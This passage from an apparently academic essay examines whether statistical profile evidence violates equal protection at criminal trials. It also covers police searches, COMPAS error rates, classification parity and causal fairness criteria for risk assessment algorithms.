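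The offset is exact only if the chance of conviction rises in proportion to the odds of guilt. For an innocent A, the testimony has a 0.2 probability of multiplying the odds by 4. The rest of the time the witness doesn't incriminate the defendant, which is evidence of innocence and divides the odds by 4. The average multiplier is therefore 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25, which is exactly 1. For an innocent B it is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (0.2/0.9), which is also 1. If the chance of conviction did rise in proportion to the odds, the witness would not, on average, increase the risk of conviction for any innocent person in either group.

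This calculation explains what is special about profiles better than the 2020 paper's own account does. An innocent person may or may not match the next witness's description, and the two possibilities balance. Profiles lack this balance, because for an innocent Hmong defendant in Vue, the statistic multiplies the odds of guilt by 16 at every trial where the prosecutor uses it. Di Bello and O'Neil observe that only two ways of weighing a profile would keep the risks equal. The jury could give it no weight against those who fit it, or equal weight against those who don't, and they write that "neither assessment is correct."

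But real juries can't make the chance of conviction proportional to the odds, because that chance can't exceed 100 percent. A standard of proof is also supposed to work more like the threshold in the example. Di Bello and O'Neil assume only that more probative evidence makes conviction more likely, which isn't enough to guarantee equal risks. So they can say that weighing eyewitness evidence correctly tends to reduce the inequality, and that it doesn't always favour the same group, but not that correct weighing always satisfies equal protection.

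Sometimes there is no discount. Suppose the police look twice as hard for witnesses in the neighbourhood where the As live. Witnesses there incriminate the guilty with probability 0.8 and the innocent with probability 0.2, while in the Bs' neighbourhood the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 4 in both places, so the jury should give the testimony equal weight. With other evidence at 5 to 1, innocent As again face a 2 percent risk of mistaken conviction, and innocent Bs a 1 percent risk.

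The jury also has to know the error rates. Di Bello and O'Neil infer that equal protection requires courts to admit statistics on the reliability of witnesses and laboratories. American courts usually have no duty to inform jurors about eyewitness reliability, though the Supreme Court of New Jersey required jury instructions on the subject in *State v. Henderson* (2011).

Some of these corrections would require jurors to take race into account. Di Bello and colleagues imagine that prejudice and disadvantage lead members of one race to live in more violent neighbourhoods, where more people own guns. Police who search the home of an innocent member of that race are then more likely to find a bullet matching the one from the crime scene. To correct for this, a jury would have to give the bullet less weight when the defendant belongs to that race. Di Bello and colleagues accept this, because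 they object to unequal risks and not to every use of race. A court that reads Vue as a ban on weighing a defendant's race might disagree.

### Do profiles bear on the crime charged?

So far the argument has assumed that profiles are evidence of guilt. In their 2026 paper, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi deny this. They distinguish the generic hypothesis that a defendant has committed, or will commit, some crime of a certain type from the specific hypothesis that the defendant committed the crime charged. Their argument runs as follows:

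1. A criminal court normally has to decide only the specific hypothesis.
2. Crime statistics lump together offences committed in many different circumstances, so they support the generic hypothesis.
3. Using them to support the specific hypothesis requires the assumption that the profile is about as common among people who commit the crime in the circumstances of this case as among everyone who commits that type of crime.
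4. This assumption is true only if the profile is about equally common in all circumstances, or if the circumstances of this case happen to be typical.
5. A court can't assume either without substantial evidence.

They contrast profiles with case-specific evidence, which relates to the time, place and manner of the crime. A defendant's fingerprints on packets of drugs are case-specific because we presume the defendant left them by handling those drugs. A witness's report of a young man running from a burglary is also case-specific, but a statistic that young men commit more burglaries is not, even though both point to young men. Motive counts as case-specific when it consists of, for example, a documented conflict with the victim. The 2026 paper thus distinguishes motives from profiles, as the 2020 paper does, but for a reason unrelated to fairness.

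A numerical example supports the third and fourth steps. Suppose burglaries are split equally among four contexts. The share of burglars with earlier convictions is 40 percent in wealthy areas by day, 70 percent in wealthy areas at night, 90 percent in poor areas by day and 95 percent in poor areas at night. The overall share is about 74 percent, so if 1 percent of the general population has such a conviction, the generic likelihood ratio is 74. But for a burglary in a wealthy area by day, the correct ratio is 40. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi add that someone who didn't know the context would have no justified estimate, since the share could be anywhere from 40 to 95 percent.

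The example undermines their conclusion more than it supports it. A ratio of 40 is very strong evidence, raising even odds to 40 to 1, a probability of nearly 98 percent. A ratio of 95 would give 99 percent. A juror who didn't know which of the four contexts applied would still know that the ratio was at least 40, and could reasonably use the average of 74. Elsewhere the same paper puts the ratio for the specific hypothesis close to 1, which is hard to reconcile with 40. The profile would be worthless only in a context where it was no more common among the burglars than among the other people who might have done it. That could happen if the burglary took place in a hostel where every resident had a burglary conviction, but that isn't usual.

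Uncertainty about a ratio does not normally make evidence worthless either. Eyewitness accuracy varies with the light, the distance and the witness's eyesight, and jurors rarely have precise figures for any of these. *Decision-theoretic and risk-based approaches to naked statistical evidence* raises a similar problem for Di Bello's earlier argument.

In another example, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi suppose that case-specific evidence makes it 50 percent likely that a man committed a particular burglary, and that infallible evidence then establishes that he has committed, or will commit, a burglary at some time. They say it isn't clear why this should make him more likely to have committed the one in question. But if he committed this burglary, he has certainly committed a burglary, whereas most people who didn't commit it never commit any. If only one in a hundred of them does, the new information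 multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability from 50 to 99 percent. If the infallible evidence is instead a conviction for some *other* burglary, its value depends on how many burglars have such convictions, which is 40 percent or more in the four-context example.

Their view may appeal partly because of a true point about causes. A man's record would be the same whether or not he had committed the latest burglary, while his fingerprints would probably not be on the window if he hadn't. But the likelihood ratio compares how common a record is among people who committed the crime and people who didn't, and the two rates can differ greatly even though the crime has no effect on the record. The difference in causes might still matter for something other than probability. On Martin Smith's theory of normic support, evidence supports a conclusion if its presence would need explaining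 if the conclusion were false. If the man is innocent, his fingerprints on the window need explaining in a way that his old conviction doesn't. Someone could hold that a guilty verdict requires this kind of support and still accept that a profile raises the probability of guilt.

The demand for specific evidence is more compelling in Vue. O'Hara's figure concerned the opium trade in the Twin Cities, but the package arrived in Sioux Falls. The jury heard no evidence that the same people controlled the trade there, or that smugglers who sent opium through rented apartments resembled smugglers in general. A careful juror should therefore have trusted the figure less, but probably not ignored it.

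If Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi were right, the 2020 argument would fail at its fourth step. Rational jurors would give a profile no weight, so admitting it wouldn't raise anyone's risk of mistaken conviction, and equal protection would be no reason to exclude it. Courts could still exclude it as irrelevant. Profiles would endanger innocent people if jurors mistakenly thought them relevant, but this is the familiar worry about juror error that Di Bello and O'Neil set aside at the start. On the 2026 view, the fault would lie with the fact finders, whereas Di Bello and O'Neil had concluded that "the fault lies with profile evidence, not with the fact finders".

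A weaker version of the 2026 view is more plausible. It holds that profiles are usually less probative than the overall statistics suggest, which would only limit the 2020 argument. In the earlier numerical example, a ratio of 10 took the odds just past the threshold for conviction. If the ratio in the circumstances of the crime were 9, the odds would reach only 18 to 1, and juries would acquit all the innocent people who fitted the profile.

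## Policing, statistical discrimination and predictive algorithms

Police use profiles too. If officers search drivers from one ethnic group more often because members of that group carry drugs more often, innocent drivers from the group face a higher risk of a mistaken search than other innocent drivers do. This looks like the inequality Di Bello and O'Neil object to at trial, but they end their paper without condemning it in policing. They think a higher risk of being searched might be justifiable to innocent citizens, even though a higher risk of conviction is not.

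### Searches and convictions

Di Bello and O'Neil consider two defences of police profiling, and find both in the work of Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser and of David Boonin. One is that we can reasonably expect innocent citizens to put up with extra searches for public security, provided society does its share for them in other ways. The other is that the searches may benefit the people searched. If a group's criminals mostly harm innocent members of the same group, those members also gain the most when crime falls, and may gain more than they lose from the searches.

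Annabelle Lever and Randall Kennedy doubt that innocent Black Americans benefit overall. The searches also harm them more, since people who already live with injustice and stereotyping are more likely to find a search humiliating. Even if innocent Black Americans did benefit overall, Di Bello and O'Neil would not accept that as grounds for a higher risk of conviction, since the state must justify that risk to people as defendants.

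This contrast depends on how we divide the process into stages. A driver whom police have pulled over is no longer just a citizen weighing a policy's benefits and burdens. At that stage, a higher risk of being searched is not in the driver's interests. If equality before the law applies at every stage, as Di Bello and O'Neil hold, the driver seems to have the same complaint as the defendant. They could reply that a search may take ten minutes and a prison sentence ten years, so the state may offset the search, but not the sentence, against a citizen's other gains. That is plausible, but then the severity of the burden matters more than the stage at which it is imposed.

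Police profiling also affects who is tried. Suppose it doubles the chance that an innocent member of one group will face a charge, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Even if juries convict 5 percent of innocent defendants from every group, an innocent member of that group is twice as likely to be mistakenly convicted as an innocent person outside it. Equal protection does not cover this disparity, because it concerns only how the risk of mistaken conviction is distributed among innocent defendants.

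### Traits that people choose

Di Bello and O'Neil were reluctant to hold people's past choices against them at trial. For Jorgensen, it matters a great deal whether someone could have avoided a burden, and the criminal law may use a trait as a predictor only if it meets at least three conditions:

- **Control:** people can deliberately change the trait, and law-abiding people have a real chance of avoiding it.
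- **Transparency:** the public knows that the state uses the trait, and knows enough about how to criticise or reform the practice.
- **Burdens:** if the predictor imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, it also brings those same people benefits that outweigh them.

The table applies both views to a range of traits, including some that only one of the two papers discusses.

| Trait | Equal protection at trial (2020) | Jorgensen's conditions |
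|---|---|---|
| Race, gender, age, a gene | Excluded | Excluded, because nobody can choose them |
| Low income, little education, a poor neighbourhood | Excluded | Excluded, because they are hard to escape and often result from injustice |
| Being unmarried | Excluded | Probably excluded, as too personal a choice to penalise |
| An earlier burglary conviction | Excluded | Unclear: burglary is avoidable, but Jorgensen rules out earlier police contact as a predictor |
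| Membership of a violent organisation | Excluded, with some doubt | Allowed |
| Buying a large quantity of ammonium nitrate | Excluded as a general statistic, allowed as evidence of preparing the crime charged | Allowed |

Equal protection has no transparency requirement, since a secret profile and a published one create the same inequality. The usual argument for secrecy is that criminals would drop the trait if they knew the profile, and still commit the crime. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only when the trait is weakly connected to the crime and easy to drop. If the trait is membership of a violent organisation, publishing the profile gives people a reason not to join.

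The burdens condition is in one respect more permissive than equal protection. Jorgensen includes the risk of false conviction among the burdens that benefits can outweigh, and so seems to allow this kind of offsetting at trial. Di Bello and O'Neil would allow it, at most, for searches.

I doubt either view is right about every row. Choice seems to explain why the gang member has a weaker complaint than a man with the MAOA gene. But a man who served his sentence for burglary twenty years ago, and is innocent this time, also made a choice, and many people would still think it unfair to hold the old conviction against him. Di Bello and O'Neil give choice some weight when they express doubt about criminal organisations, but they don't settle how much.

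The two views also differ about the rich. Jorgensen thinks prediction is most promising for fraud, wage theft and other white-collar crime, where each offence has many victims and the suspects can usually cope with the nuisance of extra scrutiny. The equal protection view would allow a regulator to audit more banks, but it gives an innocent banker on trial the same claim against a profile as an innocent drug addict.

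### Does better prediction help?

Courts in the United States use risk assessment tools to inform decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. These tools use a database of earlier cases to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime or miss a court date. Di Bello and Gong, in *Informational Richness and its Impact on Algorithmic Fairness*, call algorithmic prediction a very sophisticated form of profile evidence because it combines many correlations between traits and an outcome.

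Di Bello and O'Neil's juror example suggests that a profile can remain unfair even when it is detailed enough to come close to describing a single person. They think that non-graduates would have a complaint even if the best available algorithm assigned the jurors. Di Bello and Gong seem to take the opposite view. They agree that prediction gives innocent people with the wrong traits a higher risk of error, but they recommend finer predictors as the remedy.

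The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two algorithms predict different things. The algorithm that assigns jurors predicts whether a defendant would reoffend *if guilty*. Even if its predictions were perfect, it could still assign six jurors to an innocent person. Di Bello and Gong's algorithm predicts the outcome itself, such as whether someone will commit a crime, so a perfect version would never misclassify anyone.

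No real tool is perfect, so better prediction helps some people without answering the complaint of the rest. If a crude tool flags 200 out of 1,000 harmless people as dangerous and a better one flags 50, the better tool spares 150 people, but the other 50 still face a risk that their harmless neighbours don't. Designers also can't keep improving predictions by adding detail. As Di Bello and Gong point out, the more closely a tool describes someone, the fewer earlier cases match the description, and the less reliable the estimate becomes.

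### Equal error rates

Much of the debate about these tools began in 2016, when ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. According to figures Jorgensen cites from a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, COMPAS wrongly rated 40.4 percent of Black defendants who were not rearrested as likely to reoffend, compared with 25.4 percent of such white defendants. It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, rating 47.9 percent of those who were rearrested as unlikely to reoffend, compared with 30.9 percent of such Black defendants.

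These figures violate classification parity, the requirement that a decision procedure have the same error rates in each group. For two groups A and B, it consists of two equations:

P(flagged | harmless, A) = P(flagged | harmless, B)

P(not flagged | dangerous, A) = P(not flagged | dangerous, B)

At trial, "flagged" means convicted and "harmless" means innocent, so the first equation requires equal rates of mistaken conviction. This requirement sounds much like equal protection. If the two were the same, every objection to classification parity would count against the 2020 paper.

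Di Bello and colleagues accept an objection from the philosopher Brian Hedden. In this version of his example, which uses invented numbers, each person has some objective chance of committing a crime, and an algorithm calculates that chance exactly. It flags everyone whose chance is above 50 percent. The people are split between two rooms, which have nothing to do with crime.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
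|---|---|---|
| People with a 60 percent chance of offending | 100 | 350 |
| People with a 40 percent chance of offending | 600 | 350 |
| Harmless people flagged | 40 | 140 |
| Harmless people not flagged | 360 | 210 |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |

The error rate is four times as high in Room 2 because that room contains more people just above the threshold. Nobody there can complain about being in Room 2, since anyone who moved to Room 1 would have the same chance of offending and the algorithm would treat them the same way.

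Error rates can also be equal in a plainly unfair system. Di Bello and colleagues describe a jury that is more willing to convict Black defendants, and prosecutors who bring weaker cases against them. Suppose 100 innocent white defendants all face strong evidence, and the jury convicts 10. Of 100 innocent Black defendants, 50 face strong evidence, and the jury convicts 10 of them. The other 50 face very weak evidence, and the jury convicts none. The rate of mistaken conviction is 10 percent for both groups, although a Black defendant facing strong evidence is twice as likely to be convicted as a white one. The system violates equal protection, which is judged by comparing the risks that individuals face.

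Di Bello and Gong add an objection based on a computer simulation. They gave each simulated person twenty attributes, eight of which depended on group membership, and fitted models that used more and more of them. Models that used more attributes were more accurate, and the share of their positive predictions that were correct was more similar across the groups. The gaps in error rates followed no such pattern and disappeared only when a model used no information or predicted perfectly. When the models left out the attributes linked to group membership, the group with more positive outcomes had the lower rate of false positives, so unequal error rates don't always work against the same group.

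### Causal equal protection

Equal protection gives the right answer about the two rooms, but the 2020 version left it unclear which of a person's other traits to hold fixed when comparing risks. Di Bello and colleagues try to settle this by looking at causes. Their principle, causal equal protection, is that nobody should face a greater risk of misclassification "because they possess protected characteristics such as race or gender". The test works roughly as follows:

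1. Draw a diagram of what the protected trait influences and of how the court or algorithm reaches its decision.
2. Take an innocent person and imagine that the protected trait had been different. Let everything the trait influences change with it, and hold the rest fixed.
3. Keep the person innocent.
4. If the risk of a mistaken decision has changed, the system violates the principle.

Suppose an algorithm predicts crime from age. In one country most immigrants are Muslim, and because immigrants tend to be young, Muslims are younger than Christians on average. In another country most immigrants are Christian, so Christians are younger on average. Changing someone's religion would not change their age, so the algorithm treats nobody worse for being Muslim or Christian.

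The algorithm that relies on income does worse. Suppose it flags everyone on a low income, and discrimination by employers leaves 40 percent of innocent minority members on low incomes, against 20 percent of other innocent people. Because minority status lowers income, the test does not hold income fixed, so an innocent person's risk of being flagged is 40 percent for minority members and 20 percent for others. The algorithm's designers might object that it was employers who discriminated. Di Bello and colleagues reply that designers should take account of the society in which people will use their product.

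The third step of the test explains why ordinary trial evidence usually passes. Di Bello and colleagues distinguish *predictive* evidence, which is among the causes of a crime, from *diagnostic* evidence, which is among its effects. Low income can be predictive evidence, and a bullet that the shooter left behind is diagnostic. If race affects income and income affects crime, race can influence a verdict by two routes:

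race → income → verdict

race → income → crime → bullet → verdict

The second route runs through guilt, so it is blocked once we suppose that the defendant is innocent and would have been innocent whatever his race. The first route does not run through guilt, so it stays open. A court that convicts partly on income therefore exposes innocent defendants of different races to different risks of mistaken conviction.

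Di Bello and colleagues also argue that predictive evidence doesn't respond to what the defendant did. They use the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced to distinguish changing a fact from merely observing it. If a court relied only on predictive evidence, then

P(convict | do(guilty)) = P(convict | do(innocent))

If we could change only whether someone committed the crime, and nothing that came before it, the chance of conviction would stay the same. A man's income last year doesn't depend on whether he robs a shop today.

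Their conclusion that innocent people would run the same risk of conviction as guilty people is misleading. Suppose 10 percent of people commit a crime, and half of them and a fifth of everyone else have low incomes. Convicting everyone with a low income would convict 50 percent of the guilty and 20 percent of the innocent. The formula is still correct, because 23 percent would be convicted whether everyone were made guilty or everyone innocent, as long as their incomes stayed the same. But both papers define the risk of mistaken conviction as an ordinary conditional probability, which here is 20 percent. The formula supports a different complaint, that a poor person could not have avoided conviction by staying innocent.

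Diagnostic evidence can also violate the principle. In the earlier example of the matching bullet, race affects which neighbourhood people live in, and so whether they own a gun, even among the innocent. If the jury corrects for this by giving the bullet less weight, race directly influences the verdict. Some other causal accounts of fairness would forbid that, but Di Bello and colleagues allow it. As with eyewitnesses, the correction may not close the gap in risk.

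They tentatively suggest that this remedy isn't available for predictive evidence. A jury can separate what a bullet indicates about guilt from what it indicates about the neighbourhood. But low income predicts crime equally well whatever its cause, so removing the influence of race means losing some accuracy.

### Which traits count?

The limit to protected traits first appears in the 2024 paper. In a 2023 workshop note, Di Bello and colleagues called the use of statistical profiles unfair "irrespective of the nature of the group in question".

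The limit avoids the problem of the burglar's footprint and also leaves some room for prediction. Any trait an algorithm uses changes the scores of people who have it, so a principle that covered every trait would rule out every risk assessment tool. Under the narrower principle, a tool can still use traits that race, gender and the like do not influence.

The drawback is clear in a case where two innocent men, one Black and one white, are on trial for burglary with identical criminal records and identical evidence against them. Suppose that police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, so that being Black makes a record more likely. Only the Black defendant can say that his race increased his risk of mistaken conviction, though both men face the same risk. Under Di Bello and O'Neil's 2020 account, both would have had a complaint.

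Perhaps the Black defendant has a special grievance, because the trial adds to the harm of discriminatory policing. But Di Bello and colleagues don't want the principle to depend on past injustice. They imagine that members of a certain race earn less only because their culture places little value on competing for money, and say an algorithm based on income would still be unfair to them. If no injustice is needed, it is hard to see why a risk that comes from race is unfair when an equal risk that comes from a gene is not.

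### Bail and sentencing

Di Bello and O'Neil say that the principle can be generalised, but they keep to criminal justice and leave open how far it extends beyond trials. Extending it even to bail is difficult. A trial court that gives up profiles can use fingerprints and witnesses instead, but a judge deciding on bail is concerned with a crime that hasn't happened, so all the evidence is predictive. The judge can drop the predictors that race influences, treat the same score differently for different races, or stop predicting.

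Removing race from the data doesn't solve the problem. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, warn that a machine-learning tool with enough data may find a perfect proxy for race, a combination of other facts that predicts recorded reoffending so well that adding race would change nobody's classification. Causal equal protection forbids such a tool if race influences those facts in a way that makes the risks unequal. If the facts merely correlate with race, as age did with religion, the principle allows it, even though the same people would be flagged. Jorgensen's control condition would be harder to meet, since Davies and Douglas knew of no widely used tool that relied only on things people can control.

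A gentler proposal is to use predictions only in defendants' favour, for instance by waiving bail for those with low scores. Jorgensen notes that the median bail in the United States, $10,000, was about eight months' income for the typical person in jail awaiting trial, so this could help many people. The proposal resembles using profiles that help the defendant at trial, which Di Bello and O'Neil were inclined to permit. Jorgensen worries more about the defendants who would still be detained. Once only marginalised defendants face detention, the majority has less reason to care, and a partial reform may be worse than none. Jorgensen would rather abolish cash bail.

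Sentencing raises a further difficulty, because the defendant is guilty. A wrong prediction of reoffending harms someone who has committed a crime but would not commit another. The right Di Bello and O'Neil defend belongs to innocent defendants. It would take a new argument to show that a convicted burglar who would not reoffend has an equally strong claim not to serve longer than other burglars who would not reoffend.

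It is also hard to find out whether a court satisfies the causal principle. Researchers who study racial disparities in sentencing usually compare defendants with similar legal circumstances. Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant use causal diagrams to show how this can introduce bias, since many of those circumstances depend on judges' discretion. If judges are harsher on Black defendants when deciding one of these circumstances, comparing only defendants who received the same decision hides part of the effect of race. Di Bello and colleagues' rule that whatever race influences must be free to vary avoids this mistake, but researchers can follow it only if they know what race influences.

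Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that we can learn much about what happens to people from the statistical properties of algorithms, and thinks we should study the institutions that use them. Jorgensen gives an example of why this matters. Suppose a high score is enough to justify a harsh decision, but judges may also make one without a high score. A biased judge can then ignore a low score, and a biased tool adds its own mistakes to the judge's. An innocent defendant's risk of a harsh decision depends on both the judge and the tool, so equalising the tool's errors would not equalise that risk.
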